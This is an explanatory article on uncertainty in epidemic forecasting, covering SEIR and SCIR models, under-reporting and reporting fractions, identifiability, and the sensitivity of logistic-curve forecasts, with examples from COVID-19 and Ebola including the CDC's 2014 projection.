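# Uncertain case counts and parameters in epidemic forecasting, and the case for stochastic models

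## What must an epidemic model know in order to forecast?

Epidemic forecasting means estimating how many people an infectious disease will infect, send to hospital or kill over the coming days, weeks or months. Health services use forecasts to plan staffing, vaccination and limits on contact between people. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, begin their history of the mathematics with Daniel Bernoulli, who calculated in the eighteenth century how far inoculation against smallpox would lengthen life. Many current models descend from equations that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. These compartmental models sort a population into groups by stage of disease and specify how fast people pass from one group to the next.

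### The SEIR model

The SEIR model has four groups. Susceptible people (S) can catch the disease. Exposed people (E) have caught it but cannot yet pass it on. Infected people in the model's narrow sense (I) are infectious, and recovered people (R) are no longer infectious and have become immune. If N is the size of the population, four equations give the rate of change of each group:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

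dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. Since only a share S/N of the population is susceptible, the I infectious people cause βSI/N new infections a day. Exposed people become infectious at rate σ, which ends the latent period (the incubation period, in the clinical sense, ends when symptoms begin). Infectious people recover at rate γ. The latent and infectious periods last 1/σ and 1/γ on average, or four days each if both rates are 0.25 per day.

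The model is deterministic because the three rates and the starting size of each group determine exactly one future course for the epidemic. It is simple because it makes strong assumptions: everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, everyone is equally easy to infect, and the rates never change. Modellers can relax these assumptions by splitting the population by age or place, but as Huang and Morris note, every added compartment brings parameters that are hard to estimate.

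### Reproduction numbers, growth and final size

In a wholly susceptible population, one infectious person infects β people a day for an average of 1/γ days, or R0 = β/γ people in total. R0 is called the basic reproduction number. As immunity builds up, more contacts are with people who cannot catch the disease, and the total falls to the effective reproduction number, Rt = R0 × S/N, where S/N is the susceptible share of the population. Behaviour can also change Rt. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* (Gostic, McGough and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general form for SIR and SEIR models, in which Rt is the transmission rate at time t multiplied by the susceptible share and the mean duration of infectiousness. The epidemic grows while Rt is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

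Neither number gives the speed of an epidemic. To find that, take the first weeks, when S/N is close to 1. The exposed and infectious groups then both grow in proportion to exp(rt), where r is the growth rate per day. Putting this form into the second and third equations gives (r + σ)E = βI and (r + γ)I = σE. Multiplying the two together, cancelling E and I, and dividing by σγ leaves

R0 = (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ)

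With R0 = 2 and four days in each stage, (1 + 4r)² = 2, so r is about 0.104 per day. The doubling time is ln(2)/r, or 6.7 days.

R0 and r are linked through the generation time, the interval between a person's own infection and the infections that person causes. In this example it averages eight days but varies a good deal. If it were always exactly eight days, R0 would equal exp(rT), where T is the generation time, and the same R0 of 2 would mean a doubling time of eight days. This formula appears in *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*. The general rule, given in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, depends on the whole distribution of generation times, not just their mean.

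The equations also fix how many people catch the disease before the epidemic ends. Dividing the first equation by S and integrating over the whole epidemic gives the logarithm of the share who escape: it equals −β/N times the total number of days that people spend infectious. If z is the share of the population that the epidemic infects, that total is zN/γ, because each infected person contributes 1/γ days on average. When nearly everyone starts out susceptible, the result is the final size equation:

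z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* gives a shorter derivation of the final-size equation. The zN infected people transmit R0 times each, so the average member of the population receives R0 z transmissions. If these are distributed at random, the probability of receiving none is exp(−R0 z), which is the share of the population that escapes infection.

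Repeated substitution solves the equation. Starting from z = 1 with R0 = 2, the successive values are 0.865, 0.823, 0.807 and 0.801, and they converge to 0.797, so the epidemic infects about 80% of the population. Rt reaches 1 when half the population has caught the disease, and another 30% catch it while the epidemic is shrinking.

The final size equation does not contain the rate σ, so a longer exposed stage slows the epidemic without making it smaller. A more serious omission is people's reactions. The derivation requires each person's susceptibility to stay the same throughout, and *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* notes that this can fail when people take precautions because many others are ill. The 80% figure therefore assumes that nobody changes their behaviour in response to the epidemic.

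### What the forecaster has to supply

To run the model forward from today, a forecaster needs four inputs.

| Input | Place in the model | What surveillance supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Current infections | E and I today | Reported cases, which are incomplete and late |
| People still susceptible | S today | No direct count; antibody surveys and past cases allow estimates |
| Rates | β, σ and γ | No direct measurement; case histories and contact tracing inform σ and γ, and the trend in cases informs β |
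| Future behaviour | Changes in β after today | Nothing |

Surveillance measures none of these directly. Reported cases come closest, but Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues (2026) list five problems with them in *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number*. Reporting is incomplete and delayed, and it fluctuates daily for reasons such as the day of the week. Agencies may aggregate cases over periods that do not suit the generation time. Cases are also dated by symptoms or report, both of which come later than infection. Case counts therefore reflect earlier transmission, and even estimating the current state of the epidemic, known as nowcasting, requires modelling.

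How much an error matters depends on the input. During early growth, underestimating current infections by 20% makes forecasts 20% too low at every horizon, but errors in the growth rate compound over time. At the growth rate of 0.104 per day in the example above, infections multiply 18-fold in four weeks. At 0.087 per day, the rate for a fixed generation time of eight days, they multiply 11-fold.

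More accurate case counts alone would not determine a model's rates. *Accounting for uncertainty during a pandemic* (Zelner, Riou and colleagues, 2021) shows that case counts from the first weeks of COVID-19 in Wuhan cannot determine R0, the date and size of the first animal-to-human infections, the incubation period and the generation time all at once, because several combinations of these values produce the same counts. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Modelers can resolve it by adding information from other sources, such as traced pairs of infector and infected, but any error in that information carries over into the forecast.

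Future behaviour cannot be measured on the day of the forecast, so forecasters usually hold β constant, assume a scenario, or model the response itself. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) takes the last approach, joining the SEIR equations to a model of how people respond. One of its tests uses 60 days of simulated infections, with added noise and with disease parameters up to 20% away from their nominal values. Because the simulated people follow the model's own equations, this test cannot show whether real people would behave the same way.

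### Four sources of error

Parameter uncertainty is imperfect knowledge of fixed quantities. Britton and Lindenstrand (2009), in *Epidemic modelling*, illustrate it with the 2003 outbreak of SARS in China. They estimated a growth rate of 0.053 per day from daily case counts. They then let the average latent and infectious periods each lie anywhere between 3 and 11 days, and varied how much the periods differ between people. The same growth rate fit values of R0 from 1.29 to 2.51. Epidemics with those two values would infect 41% and 89% of the population, according to the final size equation. SARS infected far fewer people because control measures stopped it. Their growth rate was an average of three estimates, from 0.034 to 0.071, so the range of possible R0 values is even wider.

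Even if every parameter were known, the course of an epidemic would still be partly random. Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty*, call this aleatoric uncertainty, and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the parameters. If an epidemic could happen again with the same parameters, it would take a different course, because different people would infect one another at different times. Suppose one infectious traveller arrives in a large city, R0 is 2, and infectious periods are exponentially distributed, as the constant recovery rate γ implies. The chance of a major outbreak is then 1 − 1/R0, or one half, by a formula from Britton and Lindenstrand, whereas the deterministic model always predicts that 80% of the city will be infected.

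Observation noise is random variation in how many infections authorities report as cases. If 1,000 people catch a disease on one day and each independently has a one-in-five chance of being reported, the count will average 200 and fall between about 175 and 225 on 95% of such days. Zelner and colleagues group this noise with chance in transmission as stochastic uncertainty. For forecasting, it is better to keep them separate, because a case that goes unreported by chance changes only the count, whereas an infection that fails to happen by chance removes all the later infections it would have led to.

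A model has structural error when its equations are wrong. For example, it may be wrong about whether immunity lasts. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* simulates the loss of immunity by returning recovered people to the susceptible group at a rate ρ. The epidemic dies out if ρ is zero, but the disease can come back if ρ is positive. Hardly anyone has recovered in the first few weeks, so the two versions give nearly the same curve, and early data offer little help in choosing between them.

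Many analysts fit a deterministic curve to case counts and treat every departure from it as independent noise in the data. *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (2025) argues that the observed curve is often a single realization of a random process, so the departures come partly from randomness in the epidemic itself. Analysts who ignore this may conclude that the data determine a parameter's value when they do not. Fitting the curve to running totals of cases makes the problem worse. According to *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, this practice leads to bias and makes analysts greatly underestimate uncertainty.

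### Randomness as a stand-in for missing information

A stochastic model contains random variables, so repeated runs from the same parameters and starting values give different epidemics. The most obvious reason for building one is that transmission involves chance. But a random variable can also represent a definite fact that the modeller does not know. For example, an infectious person may already have decided whether to go to a wedding on Saturday, but a forecaster who does not know the decision can only give it a probability.

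Mancy, Brock and Kao (2017), in *An Integrated Framework for Process-Driven Model Construction in Disease Ecology*, argue that stochastic models are often preferable simply because epidemiological systems are never fully known. They leave the question of whether the world is fundamentally random to philosophers. They also point out that the distinction between chance and ignorance depends on what the modeller chooses to include. For example, a farmer's response to a cattle-disease policy can be part of the system or an outside disturbance. Ghosh, Birrell and De Angelis (2023), in *An approximate diffusion process for environmental stochasticity in infectious disease transmission modelling*, apply the same reasoning to holidays, travel, weather and public behaviour. No model can include all of these, so they let transmission vary randomly to represent what the equations omit.

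A deterministic model can also produce a spread of forecasts if the forecaster runs it many times with different values of R0. Each run uses one value throughout and follows a smooth curve. A stochastic model makes new random draws throughout each run, and their effects compound.

A modeller can add randomness in three ways. The first is to draw the number of events in each time step, such as today's new infections, from a probability distribution. The second is to draw the waiting time before an event, such as the days until an infectious person recovers. The third is to make the rate of events random, so that β drifts up and down over the weeks.

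Adding randomness to a model does not correct a wrong central assumption. Gostic and colleagues point out that if the mean generation time is wrong, allowing for uncertainty around it widens the interval for Rt but does not move the estimate towards the truth. Randomness can represent missing information only to the extent that the modeller has correctly judged what is missing and how much it could matter.

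### Prediction intervals and coverage

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. To make a 95% interval for reported cases four weeks from now, a forecaster might run a stochastic model 10,000 times, drawing new parameter values for each run and simulating the reporting as well as the infections. The interval is the range of results left after discarding the 250 lowest and 250 highest. An interval for the average curve alone is narrower because it leaves out the chance events that make any one epidemic differ from the average.

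Even the wider interval reflects only the uncertainty that the forecaster built into the simulation. Huang and Morris want it to reflect the choice of model, its simplifications and the way its parameters were estimated as well. That is hard to do with a single model, because every run has the same structure.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast intervals. If 200 forecasts have 95% intervals, about 190 outcomes should fall inside them. If only 120 do, coverage is 60% and the intervals are far too narrow. Forecasters also use scores that penalise width, because intervals can easily achieve high coverage by being uselessly wide. Measuring coverage takes many outcomes, and 200 weekly forecasts of one epidemic are not 200 independent tests, because a single unforeseen change in behaviour can make many consecutive forecasts wrong.

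The check also requires an outcome that is eventually observed, such as reported cases or deaths. Milando and colleagues note that Rt doesn't qualify because its true value never appears in any data. They suggest testing Rt estimates through the case forecasts that follow from them.

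## How do missed and miscounted infections change a forecast?

An infection enters the official count only if the infected person takes a test, the test comes back positive, and the laboratory or clinic sends the result to the agency that compiles the figures. The reporting fraction is the share of infections that meet all three conditions. Forecasters often have to guess it, and it can change within weeks.

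### Why counts are wrong

About 35 to 40% of COVID-19 cases had no symptoms in studies cited by *The Second Round of a Population‐Based Seroprevalence Study of Anti–SARS‐CoV‐2 Antibodies* (2025). That study, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, adds that other infections probably went uncounted because laboratories were overloaded and some people avoided testing.

Testing rules also differ between countries, so their case counts can measure different things. Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation*, contrast Italy with South Korea. In late February 2020, Italy stopped testing contacts of confirmed cases unless they had symptoms. In the same week, South Korea began testing 15,000 to 20,000 people a day, many of them without symptoms.

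Agencies sometimes change what they count as a case. China did so on 12 February 2020, which caused a jump in its figures. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the official totals combined suspected, probable and confirmed cases. Eisenberg, Eisenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting and Uncertainty in Modeling the 2014-2015 Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*, note that the running totals often fell from one report to the next as officials reclassified patients. When a total fell, subtracting the previous total from it to get new cases would have given a negative number.

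Counts can also be too high. The final table of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016), lists 10,678 cases in Liberia, but laboratories confirmed only 3,163 of them. Some of the other patients may have had a different illness. The model in *Assessing the Direct Effects of the Ebola Outbreak on Life Expectancy* allows for errors in both directions by letting the ratio of true to reported cases be above or below 1.

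Delays in confirming cases make a growing epidemic look smaller than it is. Li, Pei and colleagues (2020), in *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)*, estimated that until 23 January 2020, cases in China were confirmed an average of nine days after the person became infectious. If infections grow at 0.2 per day, they multiply sixfold in nine days. Even if every infection is eventually confirmed, the count at any time would then be one-sixth of the epidemic's current size.

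### How large the reporting fraction is

Antibody surveys give a fairly direct estimate of how many infections testing misses. Researchers test blood from a sample of the population for antibodies, which usually remain for months after an infection, and compare the share of people who have them with the share who have tested positive for the virus. According to *Significant relaxation of SARS-CoV-2-targeted non-pharmaceutical interventions may result in profound mortality*, about 10 to 20% of people in New York State had antibodies by late April 2020, and about 2% had tested positive. Testing had therefore found between one in ten and one in five infected people.

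These surveys are imperfect because antibodies take about two weeks to appear, a person infected twice counts only once, and vaccination also produces antibodies. *Widespread SARS-CoV-2 exposure in West Africa* (2026), a study of 20,748 people, avoided the vaccination problem in Burkina Faso and Ghana by testing for antibodies to a viral protein that the vaccines there did not contain. Across the region, far more people had antibodies than routine case reports implied, including many who had felt well for the previous four weeks.

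Models can give an estimate sooner. Li and colleagues fitted a model of 375 Chinese cities, linked by travel, to each city's reported cases. They estimated that 14% of infections between 10 and 23 January 2020 were reported, with a 95% interval of 10 to 18%. That leaves 86% undocumented, which Faranda and colleagues quote as 80 to 90%. Each undocumented infection was about 55% as contagious as a documented one, but there were so many that removing their transmission from the model cut reported cases by 79%. Infection rates among foreigners evacuated from Wuhan supported the estimate. For 24 January to 3 February, after China had restricted travel and expanded testing, the estimated reporting fraction was 65%. Li and colleagues advise caution about this figure because behaviour and control measures were still changing.

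Surveillance missed most Ebola cases in Montserrado, the Liberian county that includes the capital, even though Ebola is much harder to overlook than a mild cough. *Characterizing the dynamics underlying global spread of epidemics* estimated the reporting fraction from local case counts and the dates on which air travellers carried the disease abroad. The estimate was 18% by 6 July 2014 and 30% by 17 August, after new treatment units had opened. Gignoux, Idowu and colleagues (2015), in *Use of Capture–Recapture to Estimate Underreporting of Ebola Virus Disease*, applied a different method to the same county. Capture–recapture compares separate lists of patients, and the less the lists overlap, the more patients are probably missing from all of them. A capture–recapture estimate of the reporting fraction for about the same period was 34%, with a 95% interval of 26 to 50%.

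Since many countries cut back individual testing, several recent estimates of infections have come from virus in wastewater. Researchers measure how much viral genetic material reaches a treatment plant and divide it by the amount one infected person is likely to shed. *Wastewater surveillance as a predictive tool for COVID-19* (2025) estimates 2.26 million infections in Chengdu, China, during a wave in 2023, about 33 times the 68,190 registered cases. That would be a reporting fraction of 3%. The estimate has a wide range, from 12 to 58 times the registered cases.

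Reporting can differ greatly between places in the same country. *Wastewater surveillance overcomes socio-economic limitations of laboratory-based surveillance when monitoring disease transmission* (2025) compares two South African districts, each served by its own sewers. For every 100 reported cases, there were about 2,700 infections in one district and over 63,000 in the other, poorer district. Both figures depend on the same assumed rate of shedding, so an error in that rate would change both by the same proportion. The 23-fold gap between the districts is therefore more reliable than either figure.

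Austria now has little data to compare with its wastewater measurements. Riedmann, Chalupka and colleagues (2025), in *Estimates of SARS-CoV-2 Infections and Population Immunity After the COVID-19 Pandemic*, estimate 3.2 million infections between May 2023 and May 2024, equal to about 35% of the population, when case surveillance had largely ended. They had to raise their model's daily infections by 25% to match later antibody surveys.

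Reporting fractions can be high. Soh, Aung and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Participatory Surveillance Cohorts and Proxy Indicators to Dynamically Track Epidemic Trends*, followed 1,899 people in Singapore from September 2021 to November 2022. They used symptoms and measures of local epidemic activity to estimate how many of the illnesses that no doctor had seen were COVID-19. Estimated infections were between 1.0 and 2.9 times the official count across successive waves, so the reporting fraction ranged from about 100% to 34%. The share of people with COVID-19 who sought care fell from 26 of 31 early in 2022 to 47 of 85 late in the year.

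### The same growth with a different reporting fraction

Suppose a city of 1,000,000 people has reported 1,000 cases of a new disease. R0 is 2, and people are infectious for five days on average. For simplicity, assume they become infectious as soon as they catch the disease, so there is no exposed stage. The recovery rate γ is then 0.2 per day, and the transmission rate β is 0.4 per day. While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − γ, or 0.2 per day.

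If the reporting fraction is constant, reported cases grow at the same rate as infections. Multiplying infections by one half or by one twentieth moves the curve down on a logarithmic scale but leaves its slope unchanged. The trend in cases therefore cannot tell the forecaster which of these two epidemics is under way:

| | 50% of infections reported | 5% of infections reported |
|---|---|---|
| Infections so far | 2,000 | 20,000 |
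| Share of people still susceptible | 99.8% | 98% |
| Growth rate today, per day | 0.199 | 0.192 |
| Days until the number of infectious people peaks | about 34 | about 22 |
| Eventual infections | 797,000 | 797,000 |
| Eventual reported cases | about 398,000 | about 39,800 |

The growth rates differ by less than 4%, which noise in daily counts would easily hide. The peaks are about 11.5 days apart because the epidemic with 5% reporting already has ten times as many infections, and the other, growing at 0.2 per day, takes ln(10)/0.2 days to grow tenfold. Both epidemics eventually infect about 80% of the city, as the final size equation gives for an R0 of 2, but their total reported cases differ tenfold.

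The same applies to any outcome the forecaster scales from reported cases. If one reported case in ten has needed a hospital bed so far, the city should expect about 39,800 admissions when 50% of infections are reported and 3,980 when 5% are. Missed infections therefore make a new disease look more severe than it is and lead the forecaster to expect the peak too late.

The two epidemics later grow at different rates. If 5% of infections are reported, then by the time the city has reported 10,000 cases, 200,000 people have caught the disease and growth has slowed to 0.12 per day. With 50% reporting, growth is still 0.19 per day at that point. Even then, the slowdown would not establish that reporting is low, because people avoiding contact could also cause it.

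Correcting for missed cases can leave the estimated R0 much the same. *Estimating the basic reproductive ratio for the Ebola outbreak* fitted the same model to Ebola counts with and without such a correction. The correction raised the estimate from 1.76 to 1.90 for Liberia and lowered it from 1.49 to 1.37 for Sierra Leone.

### When the reporting fraction changes

A changing reporting fraction does alter the slope. Reported cases per day equal new infections multiplied by the reporting fraction, so their growth rates add:

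growth rate of reported cases = growth rate of infections + growth rate of the reporting fraction

Suppose infections are level, so Rt is 1, while new testing sites double the reporting fraction over two weeks. Reported cases also double, growing at ln(2)/14, or about 0.05 per day. With a five-day infectious period and no exposed stage, a forecaster who mistook this for growth in infections would estimate Rt at 1 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.25 and predict a growing epidemic. Conversely, if laboratories can confirm only 500 cases a day, the count stays at 500 once they reach that limit, even while infections keep doubling.

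The estimates for China show how large the effect can be. If the reporting fraction had risen evenly from 14% to 65% over two weeks, it would have added 0.11 per day to the growth rate of reported cases, enough to double them about every six days without any growth in infections. Transmission was falling at the time, with the reproduction number dropping from 2.38 to 1.34 by Li and colleagues' estimate. Better reporting would have hidden part of that fall from anyone looking only at reported cases.

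In Montserrado, the rise in reporting from 18% to 30% over six weeks would have added about 0.012 per day to the apparent growth rate. Reported cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days, a growth rate of 0.035 to 0.046 per day. If reporting improved as much nationally as in Montserrado, between a quarter and a third of the apparent growth came from better counting. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure that reporting rose, since their 95% intervals, 7 to 33% and 15 to 48%, overlap.

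*Unreported cases in the 2014-2016 Ebola epidemic* used deaths outside hospital to estimate how completely cases were reported in Sierra Leone. Reporting differed between districts and improved at a different pace in each, which a single national correction would have missed. Correcting for these differences changed some estimates of Rt, particularly outside the capital.

Reporting delays have a similar effect at the end of the curve, because the latest days look low until the remaining reports arrive. Martinez, Aragon and Nunes (2020), in *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic*, give an example from the Brazilian states of São Paulo and Ceará. Daily reports dipped in late May 2020, probably because of delays in diagnosis or notification, and then rose suddenly. An S-shaped curve fitted to the data up to 28 May wrongly suggested that the peak was near. When Martinez and colleagues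 repeated the fit with different end dates between April and July, the predicted final total and peak date varied widely.

### Why early cases do not reveal the final total

The reason lies in the shape of the curve. Many forecasters in 2020 fitted the running total of reported cases with a logistic curve:

C(t) = a / (1 + exp(−c(t − t0)))

Here C(t) is the number of cases reported up to day t, a is the final total, and c is the early growth rate. Daily cases peak on day t0, when C(t) reaches half of a.

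Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1. Dropping the 1 gives

C(t) ≈ a exp(−c t0) exp(ct) = A exp(ct), where A = a exp(−c t0)

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line with slope c and height ln(A) at day zero. A straight line has only two parameters, so early data can determine c and A but cannot separate a from t0. A large epidemic with a late peak and a small one with an early peak give the same line.

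For example, let c be 0.2 per day. A curve with a final total of 100,000 and a midpoint on day 30 has almost the same A as one with a final total of 1,000,000 and a midpoint on day 41.5. On day 10 the first curve gives about 1,800 cases and the second about 1,830. The forecaster would have to detect a difference of less than 2% between these counts to distinguish totals that differ tenfold.

The full equation shows when the data begin to contain information about a, the final total. Dividing the logistic curve by the exponential A exp(ct) gives exactly 1 − C(t)/a, so the count is 2% below the exponential curve when it has reached 2% of its final total, and 10% below when it has reached 10%. This shortfall is the only evidence of where the curve will end. An error of 20% in the latest count can hide it until about a fifth of all eventual cases have occurred.

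The latest count matters more than the others because its shortfall is largest. If that count is too low, the epidemic appears to be slowing and the fitted total comes out too small. If it is too high, the data show no sign of slowing and almost any large total will fit. Faranda and colleagues add that an error in c has an exponential effect on the final total a, because a = A exp(c t0). With t0 at 40 days, raising c by 0.02 while holding A and t0 fixed multiplies a by 2.2.

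### Changing only the latest count

Faranda and colleagues tested this sensitivity on the first wave of COVID-19, starting with French data from 4 to 20 March 2020. Removing the most recent days changed the fitted logistic curve more than removing days from the start of the series. R-squared, the share of variation in the data that the curve explains, was above 0.99 in every fit. The forecasts disagreed with one another, yet their confidence intervals were no wider than the plotted line. The earlier warning about fitting running totals applies here, because a running total is smooth and almost any rising curve will follow it closely.

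They then assumed that only the last count was uncertain. For the UK, France and Italy, they replaced it with a random number drawn from a uniform distribution. The distribution's mean was the reported count and its standard deviation was 20% of that count, so the replacement could be up to about 35% higher or lower. They repeated this 100 times per country, fitting a new logistic curve each time.

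The UK and France were at an early stage of their epidemics. The UK forecasts varied so widely that they showed little except that cases were growing exponentially. Italy's epidemic was further along, and its forecasts varied less. Faranda and colleagues conclude that early in an epidemic, a 20% error in the last count can change the predicted final total by several orders of magnitude. Changing the first count or one in the middle of the series had very little effect.

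An error of 20% in a running total is realistic in a fast-growing epidemic. At a growth rate of 0.2 per day, the latest day's cases make up 18% of all cases reported so far, so losing that day's reports would cause an error of about this size. Faranda and colleagues recommend that forecasters run the test on their own data, by dropping the last few counts or adding noise to the final one, and report the resulting spread. They also found that an SEIR model is sensitive to random changes in its rates.

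A logistic forecast can fail with much smaller errors. In *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem added random errors with a variance of one in a million to a perfect logistic curve and refitted it 10,000 times. They call the forecast ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny changes in the data change it greatly.

Alberti and Faranda (2020), in *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths*, fitted logistic curves to running totals of cases from China and Italy, including the provinces of Hubei, Beijing and Yunnan and the regions of Lombardy, Marche and Puglia. Some fits used only the first week or two of data, and others used the first 30 days. They allowed the last count in each fit to be up to 30% too high or too low. The range of forecasts was wide in the first week and became much narrower once the epidemic had passed its peak.

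They also measured the distance between fitted and observed values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, in which 0 means perfect agreement. For China, the distance fell from 0.75 with the first week's data to 0.10 with 30 days' data, well below the test's threshold of 0.23. For Italy, the 30-day fit, which ended on 23 March, still had a distance of 0.35, above the Italian threshold of 0.30, and failed to predict the following days. Another week of data reduced the distance to 0.15. The thresholds are only a rough guide, because the test assumes independent observations and each running total includes the cases counted in earlier ones.

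Italy's national curve also combined epidemics at different stages. Puglia, in the south, had so few cases in the first two weeks that Alberti and Faranda could not fit a curve to them. Even at the beginning of April, the predicted date of its peak depended heavily on which days they included, while the estimates for Lombardy and Marche were more stable. Waiting 30 days after the first case therefore does not guarantee a reliable forecast. Reliability depends on whether growth has visibly slowed, and once it has, a forecast of the peak is less useful to a hospital.

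### A good fit with the wrong population

A mechanistic model, one built from equations for transmission, can also match the reported cases for the wrong reasons. Faranda and colleagues fitted an SEIR model to China's running total of cases. They took its rates from earlier studies, which gave an R0 of about 2.7, and searched for the starting numbers of susceptible and infected people that best matched the data. The best fit started with 6 infected and only 88,000 susceptible people, although Hubei, the province where the epidemic began, has about 58 million inhabitants.

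The final size equation explains the result. With an R0 of 2.7, an epidemic infects about 92% of a susceptible population, and 92% of 88,000 is roughly 81,000, about where China's running total had levelled off. Because the model's transmission rate could not fall, the modelled epidemic could end only when too few susceptible people were left to sustain it. The fitted population therefore had to be small enough for this to happen when China's case count levelled off.

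Faranda and colleagues suggest that the population may be small because surveillance missed most infections or because confinement kept most people from being exposed. Under-reporting alone cannot explain it. If everyone in Hubei had been susceptible and the constant R0 of 2.7 were correct, the count would have included only about 0.15% of infections, far below the 14% that Li and colleagues estimated even before the travel restrictions. The lockdown must therefore explain most of the gap. A forecaster who used this model to decide whether to lift the restrictions would have concluded that hardly anyone was left to infect.

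A low reporting fraction and a small population at risk have the same effect on reported cases, because both enter the model as multipliers. Halving the reporting fraction and doubling the population at risk leaves the predicted count unchanged. In their Ebola model, Eisenberg and colleagues therefore combined the reporting fraction, the share of people at risk and other unknowns into one factor, k. They fitted the model to running totals of cases and deaths up to 1 October 2014, with 1,000 sets of parameters for each country. Values of k from 0.001 to 1 fitted about equally well. The forecasts for the next two months varied widely, because the epidemic soon runs out of people to infect if k is small but keeps growing if k is large.

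The single best-fitting version nevertheless followed the October counts closely and November's less closely, and it correctly predicted that the epidemic would slow in Liberia and continue to grow in Sierra Leone. This is weaker support than it appears, because the forecast did not include new control measures, so the modelled epidemic could slow only by running out of people at risk. International aid increased sharply from October, and people were changing how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. The forecast may therefore have predicted the slowdown for the wrong reason. The full range of forecasts better represented what the data showed on 1 October.

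### The CDC's Ebola projection

In September 2014, the CDC published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, a projection for Liberia and Sierra Leone that corrected for missed cases. In it, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues fitted a spreadsheet model to reported cases up to late August. They calculated how many hospital beds Ebola patients should have been using on 28 August and compared this with experts' estimates of the number in use. This gave a correction factor of 2.5, equivalent to a reporting fraction of 40%, which is close to the 30% and 34% estimated for Montserrado by other methods. Meltzer and colleagues warned that the factor could change over time and would be too low if full treatment units were turning patients away.

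If the trend continued without further intervention, the model projected 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million cases after the correction. Over the first two weeks, its forecasts of reported cases were 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone. But by April 2016, more than a year after the projection's end date, the two countries had reported a total of only 24,802 cases.

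That figure should be compared with the projection of 550,000, which also counts reported cases and was 22 times too high. The corrected projection of 1.4 million should be compared with an estimate of all infections. In January 2015 the CDC lowered its correction factor to 2.0 for Sierra Leone and 1.5 for Liberia, according to its *Questions and Answers* (2015). Applying these factors to the final counts gives about 44,000 infections, so the corrected projection was about 32 times too high.

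The CDC did not present either number as what it expected to happen. Its September report stated that the higher projections would become very unlikely once governments carried out the measures they were planning. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, later described the estimates as a worst case that helped persuade governments to act. They cite an analysis that credits treatment units, community care centres and safe burials with preventing 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October 2014. Nobody can observe how many cases would have occurred without the response, so the final count does not prove that the projection was wrong about that scenario, but it does show that the projection was a poor guide to what would happen. Most forecasts of the epidemic predicted many more cases than occurred, according to Chretien et al. in *Mathematical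 modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, which covers 66 modelling studies.

The correction for missed cases contributed little to the error, and the assumption of constant growth contributed far more. Lowering the correction factor from 2.5 to 1.5 reduces a forecast by 40% at every horizon. Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 cases by 31 August, and their combined total was doubling about every 20 days. At that rate, it would have reached about 400,000 by 20 January, 142 days later. With a doubling time of 40 days, it would have reached only about 34,000. The CDC's figure is higher than 400,000 because Liberia's cases were doubling faster than the combined total.

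## Would complete and accurate data make an epidemic predictable?

Missed cases, late reports and changing definitions cause part of the error in epidemic forecasts. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue that even with perfect counts, nobody can calculate with certainty when an epidemic will peak until it has peaked. Their evidence is a model of Spain's first COVID-19 lockdown and a test on error-free simulated data.

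### Slowing an epidemic and stopping it

Their SCIR model is an SIR model (SEIR without the exposed stage) with an extra group, C, of susceptible people in confinement. People enter confinement at rate q. They leave it at rate p, because they have essential jobs or because they stop complying. Nobody catches the disease while in confinement. If γ is the combined rate at which infected people recover or die, the equations are:

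dS/dt = −βSI/N − qS + pC

dC/dt = qS − pC

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

While infections are rare, the share of people outside confinement depends only on p and q. On day t of the lockdown it is

S/N = [p + q exp(−(p + q)t)] / (p + q)

This share falls from 1 towards p/(p + q), so Rt falls from R0 towards R0 p/(p + q). If that final value is below 1, infections eventually decline, which Castro and colleagues call inhibition. If it is above 1, infections keep growing, but more slowly, until the epidemic runs out of susceptible people, which they call mitigation. With an R0 of 3, inhibition requires more than two-thirds of the population to be confined at any one time.

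The growth rate of cases, βS/N − γ, falls as people enter confinement. It falls whether it will settle above zero, so that cases keep rising, or below zero, so that they decline. A forecaster who sees growth slowing therefore cannot conclude that the epidemic is about to peak.

Near the rates that Castro and colleagues estimated for Spain, small changes in q and p determine whether infections keep growing or peak. Their median values were β = 0.425, γ = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007 per day. With these values, R0 p/(p + q) is 2.05, so infections would keep growing at 0.022 per day. Changing q to 0.0603 and p to 0.003 lowers R0 p/(p + q) to 0.96, and the epidemic peaks on day 97 of the lockdown. Yet the two curves never differ by more than 1.2% over the first 18 days. The date of the peak is just as sensitive, since lowering p further, to 0.002, moves it from day 97 to day 65.

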